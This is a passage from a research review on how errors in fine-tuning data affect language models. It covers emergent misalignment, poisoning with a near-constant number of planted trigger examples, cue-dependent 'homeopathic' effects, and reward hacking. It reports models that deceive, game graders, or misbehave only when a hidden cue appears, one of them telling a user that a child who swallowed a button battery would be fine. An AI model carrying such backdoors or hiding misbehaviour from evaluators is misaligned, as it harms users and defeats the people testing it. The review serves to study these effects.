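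The pattern doesn't hold for all data or all models. Even with full fine-tuning, harmful medical advice led to misalignment in about 22% of answers, compared with about 1% for good medical advice. After training on insecure code, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time, whatever the LoRA rank. Ghosh and colleagues found fewer copied phrases with LoRA, so a method that makes a model less likely to repeat an error may sometimes make that error more likely to affect the model's behaviour in general.

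### Disputes about the persona

The best support for the persona explanation comes from interventions on the model's internal activity. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a small set of directions associated with reckless speakers, then blocked them throughout training on bad data. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without the persona.

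Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that describing the effect as a persona makes it sound more general than it is. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each model's internal representations of 822 user prompts were to those of the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Harm did not follow this pattern when a prompt simply told a model to act as an evil character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

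The format of the training data affects this distance. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions with the same content, and made similar changes to other datasets. Misalignment was about half as common with the code format as with the advice format. The internal changes caused by medical and financial advice pointed in similar directions, but those caused by insecure code had almost nothing in common with them.

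Drake and Eberstadt report that steering a model away from the persona while it trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from about 24% to about 50%. A persona feature may therefore contribute to the effect without simply turning it on or off, and how far an error spreads may still depend on how closely a new question resembles the training data.

### Differences between models and between judges

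Susceptibility varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, which may explain some of its score. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and LoRA left many of its components unchanged, so its near-zero result may be a poor guide to how it would respond to full fine-tuning. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

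After fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but discrimination increased by 0.18 on the scale above. A model can therefore pass the standard test and still have changed in other ways, and two models with the same overall score can differ in what they do wrong.

Nearly all these figures depend on judgements by other language models. Drake and Eberstadt's judge agreed with GPT-4o on whether an answer was misaligned in 97.8% of 678 cases, and with the researchers' own verdicts in all of another 100. Li and colleagues, who used finer scores, found a correlation of only 0.60 between their judge's scores and human ratings. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the count based on a cut-off of 30 depended largely on how often the judge gave one particular score.

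Judges are probably reliable enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from zero, especially when a matched model trained on good answers takes the same test. Small differences between studies are much less informative. Even the choice of denominator affects the rate, as one of Drake and Eberstadt's models was misaligned in 6.6% of its coherent answers but 4.8% of all its answers.

### Innocent mistakes

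For anyone with an ordinary dataset, the most important objection is that most of these wrong answers were designed to be harmful. Advice that could injure someone reveals more about whoever wrote it than an arithmetic mistake does. None of these datasets has errors like the flipped labels and empty outputs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest test of honest mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor human-written answers to mathematics questions and on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software projects, alongside better examples of both kinds. Models that remained coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, whichever dataset they were trained on, and the toxic persona feature was not very active either. This suggests that real insecure code, written by people who presumably meant no harm, lacks whatever made synthetic insecure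 code cause broader misalignment.

A weakness of the result is that the comparison included only coherent models, which may have favoured ones that had trained on few of the mistakes. Models trained on human-written text could become incoherent after only five to ten updates. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data.

Fine-tuning on deliberately wrong mathematics has given mixed results. It was one of the eight domains that made GPT-4o misaligned in OpenAI's experiments. Domingues and colleagues found that a dataset of wrong mathematics scored 0.00 on the original eight questions but raised deception by 0.31. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, so the 0.31 corresponds to a rise of roughly 9 to 17 percentage points. Hu and colleagues found that Llama's deception rate was 31.1% with severely wrong mathematics, compared with 24.0% with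 correct mathematics, but Qwen's was slightly lower with the wrong mathematics, at 20.0% compared with 21.7%.

A model may score higher on deception after such training because it has become more willing to mislead people, or because it has learned to give wrong answers, as Cho's LLaMA 2 apparently did. Many deception tests check an answer against a fact that the model has learned or was just given, so a general habit of answering wrongly would look like lying.

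## Does the share of errors matter, or their number?

Some researchers look for a tolerable percentage of errors in fine-tuning data, assuming that correct examples dilute wrong ones. Others find that a roughly fixed number of bad examples can change a model's behaviour, however many good ones surround them. For a dataset as large as a million examples, a 1% limit would allow 10,000 errors, whereas a fixed limit might allow fewer than a hundred.

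### The search for a safe percentage

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* is the most direct attempt to find a safe percentage. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o for one epoch on datasets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. The wrong answers were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in coding, where all were obviously wrong. Each model answered about 100 new questions from its field, and another language model graded the answers on a five-step scale from excellent to dangerous. The table shows how many answers received one of the two lowest grades after training with obvious errors.

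| Wrong training examples | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Subtle errors did less damage at 75%, where 6% of the finance answers, 22% of the health answers and 10% of the law answers were bad. At 50%, none of the answers in the three fields were bad. The finance and health figures for subtle errors cover only about 50 answers each, and the paper doesn't explain why.

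Models trained with 10% or 25% errors gave almost no more bad answers than the untuned model, and the paper's results section calls these effects insignificant. The abstract contradicts this, saying that 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, and the discussion section adds that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose tenfold.

The misalignment scores don't show the tenfold rise either. On questions unrelated to finance or law, the models trained in those two fields gave no harmful answers when up to half of their data was wrong. When 90% was wrong, 22.5% to 46.5% of their answers were harmful. The coding models gave no harmful answers at any share of wrong data. The paper's table for health is an exact copy of the finance table, so it provides no evidence about health.

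The researchers may have confused "correct" with "incorrect". In one passage of the results section, they describe the same stretch of the curve first as 10% to 25% correct and then as 10% to 25% incorrect. The harm was dramatic when only 10% to 25% of the data was correct. Whether or not they mixed up the words, the study is poor evidence for the claim that a small share of errors ruins a model.

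The number of excellent answers did fall steeply at 10% errors, from 89 to 16 in finance, from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law. But the researchers never fine-tuned a model on fully correct data. Their "100% correct" point was the untuned GPT-4o, so the drop may come from fine-tuning itself, for example if the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own. In law, the number of excellent answers then changed little, from 9 at 10% errors to 5 at 75%, which would be strange if errors had caused the initial drop.

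The tests are also too small to establish a safe level. If a model gives no bad answers to 100 questions, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 3%. At most, the study shows that obvious errors began to do clear harm at a share somewhere between 25% and 50%.

Even that threshold may not apply to datasets of other sizes. Every dataset in the study had 6,000 examples, so 10% always meant 600 errors, and we can't tell whether the share or the number mattered. The mixture thresholds for emergent misalignment have the same limitation, because OpenAI's researchers also kept their datasets at 6,000 examples.

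### A nearly constant number

The evidence for a fixed number comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in a model's training data. The planted examples share a cue, such as an unusual phrase, and the model behaves normally unless that cue appears in a prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean data mixed with these examples.

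Their largest experiments concern original training rather than fine-tuning. They trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more clean text. Planting 250 documents was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to the cue, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the share fell by a factor of about 20 with little change in the effect.

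The fine-tuning experiments used datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One test planted examples that taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German. At all three dataset sizes, the model needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to switch more than 80% of the time. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

Dataset size had a slight effect. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples would raise the number needed by only about three, although a million is beyond the range they tested.

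The number of examples needed depends much more on how the training is done. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, it rose from 20 to 90. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. The figure of 250 is therefore not a general limit below which errors are safe.

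### What the wrong examples compete with

The two findings are compatible if correct examples outweigh wrong ones only when the model treats them as answers to the same question. When errors are scattered, the model also sees many correct answers to similar questions, so the share of errors matters. But adding clean data does not counteract errors that come with a cue found in none of the correct examples. Their number matters instead, because the model needs enough bad examples to learn the link between the cue and the behaviour.

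If a dataset with 250 bad examples grows from 10,000 examples to 1,000,000 and gains no new errors, the share of bad examples falls from 2.5% to 0.025%. But if the original dataset covers 20 kinds of question, with 500 examples of each, the share within each kind depends on how the errors are spread across the kinds and which kinds the added data covers.

| Where the 250 bad examples are | Bad share among comparable examples, dataset of 10,000 | Same, dataset of 1,000,000 |
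|---|---|---|
| Scattered evenly over all 20 kinds of question | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| All on one kind of question, and every kind grows equally | 50% | 0.5% |
| All on one kind of question, and the extra data covers other kinds | 50% | 50% |
| All with a cue that no other example contains | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the extra correct answers outweigh the errors. In the third, the overall error rate falls a hundredfold, but the affected questions still have one wrong answer for every right one. A low error rate for the whole dataset can therefore be misleading even when no special cue marks the errors.

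The last row doesn't mean that a single example with a cue would be enough. Each example changes the weights only a little, so the model needs repeated exposure. With batches of 32, one pass takes about 313 updates on the smaller dataset and 31,250 on the larger. On average, a bad example appears about once every 1.25 batches in the smaller dataset and once every 125 batches in the larger. The model trains on 250 bad examples either way, and it can learn the clean examples in between without losing the link between the cue and the error.

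### Testing the explanation

Khan and Misri ran the best test for scattered errors by repeating one of their experiments on half of the data. They compared each model with one trained on the same examples with clean labels.

| Training examples | Randomly wrong labels | Error share | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,818 | 263 | 9% | −0.2 |
| 1,413 | 275 | 19% | −5.6 |
| 2,818 | 548 | 19% | −3.4 |

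Nearly the same number of errors lowered the score far more in the smaller dataset. When the share of errors was held constant, twice as many errors lowered the score less. Both comparisons contradict the idea that only the number of errors matters. However, each noisy result comes from one run, and a second clean run on the smaller dataset scored about a point lower than the first, so the loss of 5.6 points could be nearer 4.5.

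The larger dataset also contained more correct labels, which may be why it did better. But the wrong labels still reduced accuracy. With 2,270 correct and 548 wrong labels, the model was about as accurate as Khan and Misri would expect from roughly 1,100 correct labels alone.

For errors with a cue, the German test is the most informative. Its clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers, much like the planted ones except for the cue. If they had competed directly with the planted examples, a hundred times as much clean data should have made the switch to German much harder to learn. The Llama experiments are a weaker test because the extra clean data consisted of ordinary instructions, unlike the requests in the planted examples, and might not have competed with those examples even if they had no cue.

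Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also found that the share alone is a poor guide. In their experiments with cue-marked examples, the same share could have a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one. But lowering the share by adding clean data weakened the effect once a batch contained less than one marked example on average.

The explanation above doesn't predict this decline, since the model still trains on every marked example. Perhaps the model partly forgets the link between cue and behaviour before it sees the next marked example. Souly and colleagues found that a planted behaviour faded almost completely when they continued fine-tuning on clean data alone, even though the clean examples did not contain the cue. In their mixed datasets, planted examples appeared throughout training, which may have renewed the link before the model forgot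 it. Clarke and colleagues' examples often only hinted at the behaviour, so each may have taught the model less, making the link easier to forget.

When a model has a great deal to learn, it may not retain a fact even after thousands of repetitions. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. Each biography gave five facts about a person, such as birthplace and employer, which the web text was unlikely to contradict. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Its recall began to improve steadily only when the share rose above 30%.

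Gu and colleagues attribute this threshold to limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so training favours whatever lowers the total loss most for the space it takes up. When biographies make up a small share of the data, each one contributes too little to the loss to be worth storing. Correct text on other subjects can therefore take up space needed to store a fact, even if the text doesn't contradict that fact.

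This probably matters less for 250 examples with one cue and one behaviour, because the model has only one rule to learn. The 320,000 biographies, by contrast, contained 1.6 million separate facts. When Gu and colleagues used a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, models memorised more of them. A few hundred errors in a fine-tuning dataset are unlikely to exhaust the capacity of a model with billions of parameters, but a very large number of unrelated false facts might.

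### Accidental errors with a cue

Most faulty datasets contain no planted phrase, but an accidental error can have a cue too. The clearest case is T0's broken template, whose exact wording appeared only with empty outputs, so the wording was the cue. On this account, adding correct examples could have fixed the problem only if they used the same wording.

If only some of the examples with a given template are faulty, the share matters again, but only within that template. Suppose a script damages 250 of the 1,000 examples that use one template. The relevant share is 25%, whether the whole dataset has 10,000 examples or a million. If the damaged examples also share a feature that the other examples lack, such as a missing input, the model could use it as a cue, and the relevant share would then be 100%.

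A faulty source can also leave a cue, because examples from one source often share a layout, topic or phrasing. An annotator's mistakes have a cue only if something in the prompt indicates who wrote the answer. This could happen if the annotator also wrote the instructions in a recognisable style, or handled all the questions on one subject. If the annotator only labelled randomly assigned items, the prompts don't show which answers are theirs, and correct labels from other annotators work against the wrong ones.

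Models pick up accidental cues from real training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, the model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues suggest that some feature of the prompt triggered a habit of contradicting the user, although the model could do the sum.

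They attribute such failures to developers combining separate collections of training data, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If the prompts in one collection share an incidental feature, a model may learn to respond to that feature instead of the intended situation. They traced many failures of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released its training data, to specific patterns of this kind. This can happen even when the individual examples are correct, so the finding shows that accidental cues can affect a model's behaviour, but not how many faulty examples it takes to do so.

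There is no direct evidence on that number. The experiments that separate number from share use cues chosen by researchers, and a rare phrase or an added name is easier to single out than a template made of ordinary words. Khan and Misri tested consistent errors at only one dataset size, so their results can't show how the effect of such errors changes with more data when there is no cue. The faulty Super-NaturalInstructions tasks would make a good natural test, since each task has its own instruction that could act as a cue. If the explanation is right, a model would reproduce the errors in any task that has no correct examples, however small the share of errors in the whole dataset.

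## Do clean examples and varied tasks dilute errors or isolate them?

If a model reproduces the errors of any task that has no correct examples, instruction tuning on hundreds of other tasks doesn't give the protection many people hope for. They hope it teaches the model to follow instructions in general, so that errors in one task have little effect. Correct examples may even tie the errors more firmly to certain prompts, by showing the model which prompts the errors belong to.

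### The case for dilution

Super-NaturalInstructions (Wang et al.) provides the best evidence that variety helps. It trained the 3-billion-parameter T5 on random subsets of its tasks and tested it on the 119 held-out ones. The score rose by about the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, up to 757. A smaller T5 trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost as much as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 (48.4). Adding more examples of each task stopped helping at about 64 examples per task.

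The larger model scored 54.3 with all the tasks, so each doubling of the number of tasks added about 2.3 points. By this rough estimate, removing 17 of 117 tasks would lower the score by only about half a point, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the similar scores of the two Tk-Instruct models.

Beyond 64 examples of a task, adding more doesn't make the model better at other tasks. But the model may still need many more to master the task itself, or to outweigh wrong answers in its training data.

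Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, found an even sharper effect of variety. They trained small models to apply rewriting rules to strings of letters. Given the rule "iss → art", for example, the model should turn "mississippi" into "martissippi". Every dataset had a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, however many examples of each rule they saw, while models trained on more than 1,000 could apply new ones. This suggests one way variety might protect against errors. A model that has learned to follow whatever rule is in the prompt could do a task correctly even if it was trained on wrong answers for that task.

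In a more realistic experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a code model on 20,000 programming examples, and it scored 64.2% on coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of the examples with general instructions from Alpaca raised the score to 67.1%, above the 66.4% the model reached with 75,000 programming examples. Replacing 5,000 removed nearly all of the gain. Alpaca has many errors, so the benefit of variety apparently outweighed any harm they did here, although the experiment did not test a corrected Alpaca for comparison.

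Research on choosing training data has found variety useful. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that spreading a labelling budget across tasks matched or beat more complex selection methods. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that its selection method worked best with steps to ensure diversity, but even without those steps, it beat training on the full dataset.

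These studies all changed the diversity of the data but not its errors. They show that variety can improve performance on new tasks, but they don't show that it stops a model from repeating errors. T0 still gave empty answers even though its training included many other tasks.

The number of tasks may also matter less than which tasks they are. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small models on up to 16 tasks involving whole numbers, then gave them 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. Models trained on four tasks got 0.3% right, those trained on eight got 72%, and those trained on 16 got only 21%. The set of eight included finding the *next* number, and without that task the score fell to 17%. Each model had the same total amount of training, so more tasks meant less practice on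 each, but doubling the training for 16 tasks raised the score only to 36%. If most of the benefit comes from one closely related task, errors in that task's examples could do a lot of damage that the other tasks don't make up for.

### Errors in one task among several

The closest thing to a direct test comes from image models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, trained networks on two to four tasks at once and replaced some or all of the labels in one task with random ones. In the easiest dataset, each image contains two handwritten digits, and naming each digit is a separate task. When both tasks had equal weight, the network still named the first digit well even when every label for the second was random. With four harder image-recognition tasks, most of the other weighting methods did better than equal weighting once one task had random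 labels.

These results mostly concern whether errors in one task hurt the others. He and colleagues offer limited evidence that clean tasks don't protect a faulty one from its own errors. In a set of three tasks on indoor scenes, accuracy on the noisy task fell steadily as more of its labels became random, even though the other two tasks were clean. But three tasks are very few, and each had parameters of its own, unlike the tasks in a typical instruction-tuned model.

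### Mislabelled digits

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen the effect of bad examples. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

One of their experiments uses literally wrong labels. They took a small network that already recognised handwritten digits with about 97% accuracy and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all labelled 7 and marked with a white square in the bottom right corner. The data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the square.

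They then tested the network on marked images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had only correct labels in training. It classified 9.8% of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network classified at most 0.3% of unmarked images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. The number of weight updates was the same in both cases, so with the clean images added, the network trained on each wrong label about eight times instead of 38.

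The results for the digits 0 to 4 help explain this. Without the additional clean images, the network classified 83.5% of *unmarked* 0s to 4s as 7 too. It had learned that these digits were 7s whether or not they were marked, and this rule fitted the data. The clean images contradicted the rule, so the mark became the best sign of when to answer 7.

The same 9,000 images therefore corrected the error on unmarked 0s to 4s, left it in place on marked ones, and spread it to other marked digits. The second effect fits the finding that a fixed number of bad examples can be enough to cause errors however much clean data surrounds them. The third effect is new and shows that clean data can make a cue more powerful on inputs unlike the mislabelled ones.

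### Old bird names and gamed tests

Language models showed the same pattern. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests to name a bird, each beginning with "Michael" and answered with an outdated name from an 1838 book, such as "Arctic Yager". They then asked the model general questions, such as how nations should manage immigration. When a question began with "Michael", 8.1% of the answers seemed to come from the 19th century. The share for Michael rose to 71.9% after the researchers added 20,000 requests beginning with "James" or "Alice", answered with names still in use. For questions beginning with "James" or "Alice", it stayed at or below about 6%.

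The scores probably overstate how complete the persona was. A human rater checked 220 answers that the automated judge had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the rest contained archaic fragments, which, like the coherent persona, appeared only in answers to Michael.

Another experiment concerned reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. In one example, a user asks for a definition and promises to grade it by its proportion of technical terms, and the stored answer is little more than a list of such terms. The cue was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. This technique, inoculation prompting, is meant to make training safer. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that a model learns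 less of an unwanted behaviour if its training prompts explicitly ask for it.

After training only on 970 such examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same system prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. Replacing 776 of the examples with the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system prompt, more than doubled the rate to 15.7%, even though only 194 bad examples remained. In one answer, the model told a user that a child who might have swallowed a button battery would be fine. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate of misaligned answers was 4.5%, so a test without the cue would have missed the problem.

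### What the effect depends on

Most of the follow-up tests used a stranger setup. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on 5,000 of them still answered Michael in English, even after much longer training. But when the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the second copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German.

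With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect rose and then fell as the share of bad examples grew. The model never answered in German when the lists were all clean or all bad, and its rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% were bad. A second set of runs had a lower peak, at 35% bad, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but a higher share of bad examples clearly doesn't always mean a stronger effect.

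The German answers required both the cue and enough bad examples. After the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the model stopped answering in German in every setting they tried, including some where it had done so more than 90% of the time. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 bad ones had no effect, 500 led to German answers 18% of the time, and 1,500 led to them 70% of the time.

The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the bad data. In the reward-hacking experiment, the researchers kept the share of bad examples at 20% and changed the other 80%.

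| Clean data | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|
| None (all examples bad) | 6.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 6.0% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Ordinary answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |

General instructions had no effect in the bird experiment, and in the German one they had an effect only if some ordinary number lists remained. This is mildly reassuring for datasets with many tasks. Most of their clean data is unlike any one faulty task, so it may not strengthen an error much.

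But that doesn't mean it removes the error. In an experiment that shows the limits of varied data, risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean data, unlike the earlier examples.

| Training data | Misaligned answers with the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 bad examples, no cue | – | 19.0–25.0% |
| The same, plus 30,000 general instructions | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 bad examples with a cue, plus 30,000 general instructions | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |

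The untrained model's misalignment rate was 4.8%, so dilution removed nearly all of the misalignment when the bad examples had no cue, but when they had one, it removed misalignment only from prompts that lacked the cue. The cue was an instruction to be malicious and evil, which could encourage bad answers by itself. However, a meaningless tag on 6,000 bad examples had a similar effect. With the tag, 39% to 44% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 3.6% without it. There were only two to four runs of each kind.

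Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) came to the same conclusion in *Conditional misalignment*. A model trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training examples.

### Why clean data can strengthen a cue

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits data while keeping the fitted weights small. Let each bad example have a trait value of 1 and each clean example a value of 0. The model can attribute the trait to the task, with weight t, or to the cue, with weight m. With n_p bad and n_c clean examples of the same task, it minimises

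n_p(1 − t − m)² + n_c t² + a t² + c m²

The first two terms measure prediction error, and the other two penalise departures from the original model. The constant c is much larger than a because a name is a far weaker signal than a whole task and the weights have to change more to use it.

Suppose a = 1, c = 20 and there are 20 bad examples. With no clean data, attributing the trait entirely to the task (t = 1, m = 0) incurs a penalty of 1, while attributing it entirely to the cue incurs a penalty of 20, so the best fit attributes most of the trait to the task. A chat question from Michael contains the cue but not the task, so the trait hardly appears.

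With 19 clean examples added, attributing the trait to the task would wrongly predict it in all 19, which raises that explanation's penalty to 20. The two explanations now have the same penalty, and the best fit divides the credit equally between them. With 199 clean examples, the task explanation's penalty is 200 and the cue gets nearly all the credit.

| Bad examples | Clean examples | Weight on the task (t) | Weight on the cue (m) |
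|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 199 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 199 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The last three rows all have 40 examples, and the weight on the cue is highest in the middle one, as in the experiments. The general solution is

m = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the bad examples, to 1, for the same task without the cue. If q is 0, clean data has no effect on m. If clean data is unlimited, m approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.5 for 20 bad examples but only 0.2 for five. This is why a minimum number of bad examples is necessary however much clean data there is.

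Measurements inside the German-speaking models fit this account. In a model trained only on bad lists, internal activity moved slightly towards German on prompts of all kinds. In a model trained on the mixture, it moved about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael and hardly at all when it mentioned other names.

Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, and it leaves some results unexplained. It implies that bad examples alone should never transmit the trait, but Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 bad lists without any clean ones. It also doesn't explain the role of batches, or why a simpler optimisation algorithm failed to make the model speak German.

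### Checking a dataset on its own

A model trained on one dataset alone may behave differently from a model trained on that dataset mixed with other data. A team could fine-tune a model on one contributor's examples, find nothing wrong, and add them to a collection whose clean examples supply the missing contrast. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this could also happen when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, its field could become the cue for that trait. They propose removing or standardising templates and tags that identify a source, but have not tested this.

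It is unknown how often this happens with accidental errors. The researchers either built each bad dataset or chose it for its likely effect, and only the digits had plainly wrong labels. The language models were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA. Most experiments used the name Michael as the cue, and accidental cues may be less distinctive.

### A test of task variety

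To find out whether variety itself protects a model, researchers would have to vary the number of clean tasks, keep the number of clean examples fixed, and test the model on the faulty task. Every answer in the faulty task's training data could be wrong by the same rule, such as reversed yes/no labels. The clean examples would come from a single other task in one version, and from 10, 100 or 700 tasks in the others. The faulty examples, the number of updates and the amount of training on each example would stay the same, and none of the clean tasks would be a near copy of the faulty one.

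Task variety would protect against the errors if the model repeated them less often as the number of tasks grew, even when prompted with the faulty task's original instruction. If the model answered correctly only when the instruction was reworded, variety would have confined the errors to the original wording. If it still reversed its answers with either wording, variety would not have protected against the errors, even if the model's scores on other tasks improved.

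## Does prior knowledge protect a model from wrong examples?

A model that does a task correctly after training on wrong answers may have been able to do it beforehand. On this view, a model corrects errors that contradict what it has already learned, but absorbs errors about unfamiliar things. For example, training on a wrong capital for France would do little harm, but the model would repeat a wrong birthplace for an obscure musician.

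Prior knowledge can slow a model's learning of a wrong answer, but the training loss doesn't directly protect that knowledge. For a question with two possible answers, the model's preference can be written as z = log(p(right)/p(wrong)). If we simplify by assuming that training adjusts z directly, each update on the wrong answer lowers z by η × p(right), where η is the learning rate, so no update lowers z by more than η, however confident the model was. With η = 0.1, a model that starts at 99% for the right answer needs about 56 updates before the wrong answer becomes more likely, and one that starts at 60% needs about eight. Meanwhile, training on correct answers to similar questions may raise z, so the delay can be enough to preserve the right answer, though it may not be if training goes on for long.

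### Students that outperform their teachers

The best-known evidence for this kind of protection comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Another copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's score. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

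gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one side experiment, an old image-recognition network classified 56.6% of images correctly. A stronger network reached 63.7% when trained on correct labels and 60.7% when trained on the old network's labels, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between the old network's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or about 58% of the gap. A still stronger network reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with the old network's labels, so it recovered only about 42% of its gap.

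Their main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which of two replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

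Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels mostly draw out what the student can already do. Their largest models did about as well on many language tasks with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, which supports this view. But Burns and colleagues didn't sort the training items by whether the student already knew the answer, so the scores can't show that the student resisted the errors specifically on items it knew. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that distinguishing known from unknown items is important for improving weak supervision.

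The students also copied mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisor noticeably more than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they also agreed with some of its wrong answers. On the preference task, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisor often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first epoch. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

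Students copied more errors when the errors were easier to imitate. In a simplified experiment, they were only slightly more accurate than labels whose errors they could reproduce exactly, but much more accurate than labels with the same number of random errors. Burns and colleagues also added to every prompt a sentence that gave away the supervisor's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. The students had the same prior knowledge with and without the sentence, so that knowledge gave almost no protection once the prompt revealed the supervisor's answer.

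Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently failed to bring out many right answers that the student was capable of giving.

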